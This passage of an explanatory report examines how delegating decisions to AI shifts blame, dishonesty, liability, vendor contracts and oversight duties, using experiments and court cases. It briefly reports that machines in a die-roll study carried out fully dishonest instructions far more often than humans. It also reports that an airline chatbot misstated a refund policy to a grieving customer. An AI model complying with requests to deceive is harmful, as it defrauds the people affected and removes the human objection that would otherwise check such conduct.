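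Hüholt and Szech think people talk themselves into believing the AI is capable because this makes delegating easier to justify. On a five-point scale, participants who could delegate a real decision to an AI rated its capability at 2.81 on average, compared with 2.63 when the decision was hypothetical. Among those who could delegate only to a person, the average rating was 2.47 in both cases. Since the researchers assigned participants to groups at random, the situation must have influenced the ratings. But the effect was small, and even the highest average was below the middle of the scale.

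The students' own explanations complicate this account. The published percentages imply that about 68 students delegated to the AI and 27 to a person. Around 13 in the first group and 12 in the second said they wanted to hand over responsibility. About 30 of those who chose the AI said it would make a better decision, while only one student said this about a person. So most of the extra delegation to the AI came from students who said it would decide better. They may have meant this sincerely or, as Hüholt and Szech suspect, adopted the belief because it was convenient. The researchers had not told them how the AI worked or how good it was, so they had little evidence either way.

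A manager who wants to save time can likewise adopt the convenient belief that an AI system is good enough to use without checks. A vendor's vague description of its product may make this easier to believe.

### Vague goals and dishonesty

Delegation can also make it easier to ask indirectly for something improper. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis and colleagues (2025) had 597 people each report ten private die rolls, for one cent per reported point. An honest participant would earn 35 cents on average, and one who reported a six every time would earn 60.

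Some participants reported the rolls themselves. Others had a machine report for them, and either specified what it should report for each roll, chose the data to train it on, or set only a general goal, such as maximizing profit. Neuroscience News summarizes the results.

| How the rolls were reported | Share of participants who were honest |
|---|---|
| By the participant | 95% |
| By a machine following explicit rules | About 75% |
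| By a machine trained on data the participant chose | About half |
| By a machine given a general goal | Less than 16% |

Participants in all three machine groups could have been honest with little effort. The largest differences arose from how openly a participant had to ask for a lie. *Tempted to cheat?*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, compares this to taxes. A person can tell someone exactly how to lie on a tax form, or can say "minimize my tax burden" and ignore how it is done.

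According to an abstract of *Experimental evidence that delegating to intelligent machines can increase dishonest behaviour*, the effects were the same whether people chose to delegate or had to, so the result does not depend on dishonest people seeking out the machine. But the study compared kinds of instructions, and people did not always ask machines to cheat more often than they asked human agents to. The machines were much more likely than humans to carry out a fully dishonest instruction.

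Experiments with small online payments are a poor guide to how often managers would cheat, but the mechanism is familiar from ordinary organizations. An insurer that sets its staff a tight target for the length of nursing-home stays never has to order them to ignore a patient's medical record. Similarly, an agency can pay a contractor for each refusal without writing down that valid requests should be refused. A human contractor may object to what the target implies. Using software that simply pursues the target removes that objection, unless its developer has built in a limit.

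### Why the results differ

| Study | Who assigned the blame | What was at stake | Who introduced the machine or its advice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | Nobody measured it; judges may have expected it | Misconduct after release | Legislature | Judges followed the advice |
| Feier and colleagues | The person who lost money | A small payment | Decision-maker | Slightly more lenient after a machine's failure |
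| Ozer and colleagues | US public | A death | Not the judge's choice in the story | No protection |
| Alon-Barkat and colleagues | Dutch public | Discrimination | Public organization | No lower standard, but less responsibility for an outside system |
| Tontrup and Sprigman | The decision-maker | A share of $10 | Decision-maker | Smaller gifts from those who used AI |
| Hüholt and Szech | The decision-maker | A donation | Decision-maker | More delegation to AI than to a person |
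| Köbis and colleagues | The decision-maker | A few cents | Decision-maker or researchers | More cheating when instructions were vague |

The clearest pattern is that using a machine reduces people's own sense of responsibility more readily than it changes the public's view of their responsibility. In the last three experiments, participants only had to be comfortable with their choice, and nobody complained afterward. By contrast, the judge in Ozer's story had to answer to strangers who knew that a pedestrian had died.

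The decision-maker's duties and the harm also differed. A judge holds office to exercise judgment, so people can resent the judge for leaving it to a machine. Nobody expected a student to solve picture puzzles personally. A death is far worse than losing a small payment. No experiment varied the duty and the harm separately, so it remains unclear which of them removed the protection from blame.

Kentucky's judges behaved as if the algorithm protected them from blame, but Ozer's participants gave the judge in their story no such protection. The difference may be due to who introduced the algorithm. Kentucky's judges could point to a law that recommended release, while the judge in the story had only an algorithm "designed by computer scientists and criminal justice experts." People may accept an instruction from an elected legislature as an excuse, but not software. The Dutch survey is consistent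 with this, since respondents assigned less responsibility when someone outside the organization had built the system. The German experiment fits less well, because the decision-makers had chosen the machine themselves and still received some leniency, though the effect was small and uncertain.

Judges could also be wrong about how the public would react, since their decisions depend on the blame they expect rather than the blame they would receive. Officials may therefore still hope to be excused for following an algorithm, even if a study finds that the public does not excuse them. The German students seem to have made the opposite mistake, as they did not noticeably take advantage of the leniency available to them.

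Researchers could test these explanations together by showing people the drunk-driving case with and without a law recommending that judges follow the algorithm, and asking sitting judges to predict the answers. Surveying 2,000 members of the public would cost $10,000 at an assumed $5 per response. If the law reduced blame, Albright's explanation would be much more convincing. If it made no difference but judges expected it to, telling judges the result might change how they decide.

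Only the Dutch survey measured blame for organizations, all of them public. The other studies concern individuals, namely judges, students and online participants. They can help explain why a caseworker accepts a flag or a manager welcomes a new tool, but they do not show that customers or patients would forgive a company whose AI made a mistake. A company's losses also depend on liability law and its contracts, which none of these experiments included.

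The Dutch result could still matter a great deal to a public body close to the point where checking pays. In the example of a $40 check that prevents $450 of expected loss, an agency starts checking once it bears about 9% of the loss. Suppose public criticism makes an agency bear 10% if it built the system itself but only 8% if it bought the system. Checking would save the first agency $45 per case and the second $36, so the second would skip the $40 check even if both systems made the same mistakes.

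## Liability law and purchase contracts

When an AI-assisted decision harms someone, a court may order the employee who approved it, the organization that used the system, or the vendor that supplied the system to pay, though sometimes nobody pays. Liability rules and purchase contracts determine much of *s*, the share of the loss that an organization bears in the checking model. They also affect how much a vendor spends on accuracy, which that model took as given.

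### Who pays for a wrong decision

A company traditionally owes compensation because a person acting for it did something wrong, and it can be hard to identify such a person when software made the error. Petrin (2026), in *AI Accountability from the Outside In*, still expects victims to have someone to sue in all but rare cases, because someone has usually been careless in designing, testing, choosing or supervising the system. Petrin sees narrow exceptions for harm that nobody could have foreseen even with reasonable care, and for offenses that require intent or knowledge that no person had.

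US courts faced similar questions about Colossus, a program that many insurers used from the late 1990s to value injury claims. It applied fixed rules, and insurers called it advisory. According to *AI-Assisted Decision-Making and Emerging Tort Liability* (Colorado Lawyer, 2026), courts looked at how much discretion staff really had and treated the program as part of the insurer's own conduct. The article, by a lawyer who litigates injury cases, distinguishes assistance from substitution, which occurs when heavy workloads or performance targets make overriding the output so slow or burdensome that the output effectively determines the outcome.

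An organization may be able to make the victim bear some of the loss. In Colorado, courts reduce damages by the victim's share of the fault and award nothing if that share is half or more. If an insurer's wrong refusal costs a patient $10,000 and a jury finds her 40% at fault for sending records late, she receives $6,000.

Keeping a human in the loop can also protect the vendor. *Explainability matters* (2025), a study of medical liability, notes that a manufacturer is less exposed to liability when a user remains in control, even if the system is designed to encourage the user to follow its output. The reviewer may then become what Elish called a moral crumple zone. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the supervisor who approves the last step is exposed instead of the designer of the component that caused the error.

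A victim with a good legal claim may still get nothing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that harm can be hard to trace to a particular design choice, partly because companies do not publish full information about how they manage risks. And few people will pay a lawyer $5,000 to recover a $2,000 loss.

### When an expert can check the AI

*Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) compares making the user pay for harm with making the developer pay. In its model, an expert, such as a doctor, chooses between a safe option and a risky one that may harm a patient. An AI system recommends one of them. Its output is either reliable, and therefore correct, or a hallucination, which is no better than a coin toss. The expert can pay for a check that catches some hallucinations, but she cannot see how much the developer has invested in accuracy.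 If the patient is harmed, her reputation suffers no matter who pays the compensation.

In one of their examples, if the units are thousands of dollars, the risky option earns the expert $4,000, but in 30% of cases it costs the patient $20,000 and the expert $4,000 in reputation. A check costs $200 and catches 80% of hallucinations. The table shows the expert's average gain when the AI is reliable 60% of the time and has just recommended the risky option.

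| Who pays for harm | Expert follows the AI without checking | Expert checks first |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | $1,677 | $2,303 |
| Developer | $3,613 | $2,690 |

The expert makes the check when she is liable but not when the developer is. Skipping it raises the patient's chance of harm from 1.9% to 9.7%. With these values, an expert who is not liable never checks, while a liable expert checks whenever the AI's reliability is between about 14% and 89%. Below that range she ignores the AI, and above it a check isn't worth making.

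Developer liability instead gives the developer a reason to improve accuracy. The expert cannot see the accuracy, so a developer who never pays for harm gains nothing by improving it. A liable developer saves an average of $30 per expert for each extra percentage point of reliability. The saving would be only $6 if the expert also checked, so better checking by users can weaken the developer's reason to improve the system. At the example's cost of improving accuracy, expert liability gives the better overall result if the technology starts out between about 14% and 65% reliable, and developer liability does above that.

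Making the developer liable can encourage experts to use AI, because the developer pays if it goes wrong. De Chiara and colleagues argue that it can also discourage an expert who fears for her reputation and knows she will not bother to check the AI's output. Their model does not support this if the AI's price and accuracy stay the same, because an expert who is not liable can do what a liable one would do, including checking, and never be worse off. Their proof works only if checking catches more than 100% of hallucinations, which is impossible.

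Developer liability can still reduce the use of AI if the developer refuses to sell. In the example, a liable developer whose technology starts out between about 14% and 23% reliable would lose money by selling to an expert who does not check it. If the expert were liable instead, the expert would buy the same system and check it.

A compromise that makes the developer pay only if the expert has checked works badly when a court can confirm that she ran a check but not what she found. In the example, an expert who discovers a hallucination would go ahead anyway, because having checked protects her from liability. She would gain $2,800 on average, and the developer would have to pay for the harm to the patient, which would average $6,000.

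### When users overrate the AI

*Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules* (Obidzinski and Oytana, 2025) models users who may believe that an AI is more accurate than it is. A manufacturer without competitors sets the AI's accuracy and price. The user buys a prediction, such as whether a patient has cancer, and then puts effort into learning something the AI does not know, such as whether this patient would benefit from treatment. This effort can prevent harm when the prediction is wrong, even though it does not test the prediction.

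The user pays a share α of any harm and the manufacturer pays the rest. To the user, the benefit of full effort after a prediction that favors treatment is

α(1 − q̃)(1 − v)c

where q̃ is the accuracy she believes the AI has, v is the chance that treatment would be worthwhile if the prediction were right, and c is the harm from treating someone wrongly. Suppose c is $20,000, v is 50% and the user pays for all harm. If the AI is 80% accurate, full effort prevents $2,000 of harm on average. A user who thinks it is 95% accurate expects to prevent only $500, so she makes too little effort. If the manufacturer paid half, she would count only $250 and do even less.

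Sharing liability can still help by giving the manufacturer more reason to improve accuracy. Suppose an extra percentage point of accuracy prevents $100 in losses, but users perceive only a third of the improvement. If users bear all the liability, the manufacturer can raise its price by only $33. If the manufacturer bears half, the improvement is worth about $67 to it: $50 in lower liability and $17 from a higher price. Part of that gain disappears because users make less effort as accuracy rises. Obidzinski and Oytana therefore find that sharing is better only under certain conditions. Full user liability is best when users judge accuracy correctly.

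De Chiara and colleagues reach the same conclusion for a system whose accuracy is public. So in both models, the case for making the vendor pay depends on buyers not knowing how good the product is. Both models also assume that whoever is liable can pay for all the harm. De Chiara and colleagues find that if nobody pays, experts check only to protect their reputations and developers do not invest in accuracy.

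Even companies with full liability may do too little checking. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that a company pays the whole cost of its checks, but the tools and safety knowledge that come from them also benefit others.

Chan's *Optimal Medical Liability for AI* (2026) finds that no single liability rule is best for medicine. The best rule depends on the record available to a court, and developers can design that record along with the AI's recommendation. For instance, a system might log that a doctor clicked "reviewed" but not how long she looked.

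### An airline's chatbot

In November 2022 Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that he could buy a ticket and then apply within 90 days for the cheaper bereavement fare. The airline's policy did not allow this, so it refused him the refund. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, took the airline to be arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the airline's website against another.

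The principle resembles the one in the humanities grants ruling, in which the judge called ChatGPT the government's "chosen instrument." But Air Canada had to pay only C$812.02, including interest and fees. If one in 100 misled customers brought such a claim, each wrong answer would cost the airline about C$8. That is too little to justify paying someone to read every conversation, although correcting a recurring answer could prevent many errors cheaply.

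### A hiring vendor as the employer's agent

*Mobley v. Workday* concerns whether a software vendor can be liable as well as its customers. Derek Mobley sued in 2023, alleging that Workday's screening software had discriminated against him by race, age and disability when he applied for more than 100 jobs. Workday replied that employers make the hiring decisions. In July 2024, federal judge Rita Lin let him pursue the claim that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, because the employers had allegedly handed it a task they would normally do themselves. *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), a review by the law firm Seyfarth, attributes the decision partly to a desire to avoid loopholes in liability.

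In June 2026 the court also let most of the claims under California law proceed. Lawyers discussing the ruling on Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* said that under California law, an employer's agent can be directly liable for its own discrimination. HR Dive reported that Workday had argued in January that federal age discrimination law does not protect job applicants from practices that unintentionally disadvantage older people.

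More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On November 10, 2026, Workday asked Lin to break up that group and to refuse wider class actions, which it said could include millions of applicants, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). The hearing is on March 9, 2027. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge" and says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the people who joined.

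Workday also points out that plaintiffs report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and the nearly 500 that had not. This comparison is weak evidence because the software could change how often employers reject older applicants without changing the form those rejections take. The court has not decided whether the software discriminated against anyone.

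If Mobley's agent theory succeeds, employers will remain liable and Workday will become liable too. Workday says more than 11,500 organizations use its software. Testing the software for bias once would cost Workday far less than it would cost thousands of customers to run separate tests, though each employer would still need to check how its own settings and staff affect the results.

### A credit score that decides

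Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation already limits important decisions about a person that are based solely on automated processing. An organization can make them only in certain circumstances, such as with the person's explicit consent. The German credit agency SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores, while banks decided who got a loan.

In its December 7, 2023 ruling on SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the European Court of Justice held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter a contract. Otherwise an applicant could be left without an explanation, because the bank could not explain the score and the agency could but did not have to. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the court looked at who had real authority, meaning effective control over the decision.

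A nominal signature by bank staff therefore offers less protection than before. If staff refuse 995 of every 1,000 applicants with low scores and look at little else, the bank would struggle to deny that they draw strongly on the score. If they approve 300 of those applicants after examining income records, the bank could better argue that they don't. The court set no numerical threshold, so organizations still have some reason to make a review look more thorough than it is.

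The EU's AI Act adds a duty of human oversight for high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, credit scoring and public benefits. *Operational Agency* (2026) summarizes Article 14 as requiring a design that lets people understand a system's outputs and intervene. Article 14 also mentions automation bias by name. Article 26 requires the organization using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

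These duties do not apply yet. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027, for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028, for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The SCHUFA ruling already applies, but neither it nor the Act requires reviewers to catch a particular share of errors, so an employer could train its reviewers well and still give them too many cases.

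### Does required review catch errors?

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examined 41 such policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the required oversight. Green argued that the policies also make it easier to adopt a faulty system, because agencies and vendors can blame the human reviewer when it fails. He proposed that agencies instead be required to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the proposed oversight works, then submit both for public review.

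Other field evidence is less discouraging. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied child-welfare staff in Pennsylvania after a technical fault produced some wrong risk scores. The staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong. They had other information about the families, which a reviewer who sees only a flag on the screen would lack.

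Obidzinski and Oytana cite further studies with conflicting results. In one, social workers changed their decisions when they had an algorithm but showed no significant automation bias or aversion. In another, radiologists underused AI predictions, whereas those in Dratsch's experiment followed wrong ones too often. A third found that managers relied too heavily on AI advice because they thought it came from a more structured process.

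These results support Green's demand for evidence in each case, though they do not justify assuming that review always fails. An agency could get that evidence before launch by planting 200 cases with known errors among those its reviewers check. At $40 per review, this would cost $8,000, not counting the work of preparing the cases.

### What vendors promise

Vendors' standard terms often leave most of the risk with the customer. OpenAI's consumer terms of December 2024 capped its liability at the greater of $100 or what the customer had paid in the previous 12 months. They required users to check output for accuracy before relying on it, and prohibited using output about a person to make important decisions about them, including decisions on credit, employment, housing or insurance.

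A cap of this kind preserves the buyer's reason to check. In the earlier example, an agency handles 100,000 cases, errors cause $50 million in losses, and checks costing $4 million prevent 90% of those losses. Suppose victims recover 10% of their losses from the agency, and the agency pays the vendor $500,000 a year. The table compares a vendor's promise to reimburse the agency for what it pays victims, up to one year's fees, with the same promise without a limit.

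| Vendor's promise | Agency's cost without checks | Agency's cost with checks |
|---|---|---|
| Reimbursement up to $500,000 | $4.5 million | $4 million |
| Unlimited reimbursement | $0 | $4 million |

The agency checks only under the capped contract. But the cap also means the vendor pays the same $500,000 in both cases, so it gains little by making its system more accurate. A buyer could keep both incentives by having the vendor share each loss, or by making full reimbursement depend on proof of proper checks.

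Vendors accept some risks. Microsoft promised in 2023 to protect paying customers from copyright claims over its AI's output. De Chiara and colleagues suggest that such a promise can attract customers and commit the company to preventing infringement. It also gives customers less reason to look for copied text themselves.

Payment terms can matter as much as liability terms. WISeR pays a fee for each refusal that stands, and in Australia Deloitte agreed to repay the final instalment of its contract.

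A contract between vendor and buyer does not by itself compensate the injured person. From December 9, 2026, revised EU product liability rules will make it easier to sue the manufacturer of defective software, including AI, without proving negligence. The manufacturer cannot use a contract to escape this liability. The rules cover harm such as injury and property damage, but not purely financial loss, such as from a wrongly refused loan. The EU has withdrawn a separate proposal that, according to De Chiara and colleagues, would have presumed AI operators at fault for a broader range of damage.

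### Insurance exclusions

Insurance can weaken the incentive to check. An agency that bears 10% of losses saves $45 by doing a check that costs $40. If an insurer pays four-fifths of what the agency owes, and charges the same premium whether or not the agency checks, the saving falls to $9, so the agency stops checking.

Some insurers are now excluding AI-related claims from coverage. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. These policies mainly cover injury, property damage and harms such as defamation, so the exclusions do not directly affect most claims over mistaken benefit or loan decisions. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a much broader exclusion for policies that cover professional errors and company directors.

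Excluding AI errors from coverage restores the $45 gain from checking if the buyer can afford to pay claims. A small company with few assets may go bankrupt instead, in which case victims go uncompensated, so the company has little more reason to check than before. Insurers could do better by covering AI errors and charging less to customers whose reviewers catch mistakes planted as a test.

### Nearly free AI for US agencies

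In August 2025 the General Services Administration, which negotiates purchases for US federal agencies, announced that OpenAI would provide ChatGPT Enterprise for $1 per agency for a year. Anthropic also offered Claude for $1, and Google offered Gemini for 47 cents. In September xAI offered Grok for 42 cents per agency for 18 months.

These prices let agencies try the tools without committing a budget, and many uses, such as summarizing a public document, carry little risk. But a low price doesn't reduce the cost of checking. An agency that pays $1 for the software and $40 to check each of 100,000 decisions spends $4 million on checking, which makes it an obvious target for cuts. If the contract limited the vendor's liability to a year's fees, the agency could recover at most $1. A temporary offer can also be expensive later if the agency cuts staff and then has to renew at a higher price.

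The White House's Office of Management and Budget issued two memos on AI in April 2025. One covers "high-impact" systems, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must test these systems before use, monitor them, train the people overseeing them and offer a way to appeal. They had a year to comply or stop using any system that fell short, although an agency's chief AI officer can grant a waiver. The phrase "principal basis" has the same problem as the European court's "draws strongly," because an agency can avoid the requirements by describing a decisive system as advisory.

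The other memo, on purchasing, tells agencies to avoid dependence on one vendor, protect government data and provide for continued testing in their contracts. Testing would let an agency measure the accuracy that is hidden or misjudged in the economic models. If checking a decision cost $40, the agency could check 500 random decisions for $20,000 and estimate a 5% error rate to within about two percentage points. It could then tie part of the vendor's fee to the result, which would reward accuracy without waiting for a victim to sue.
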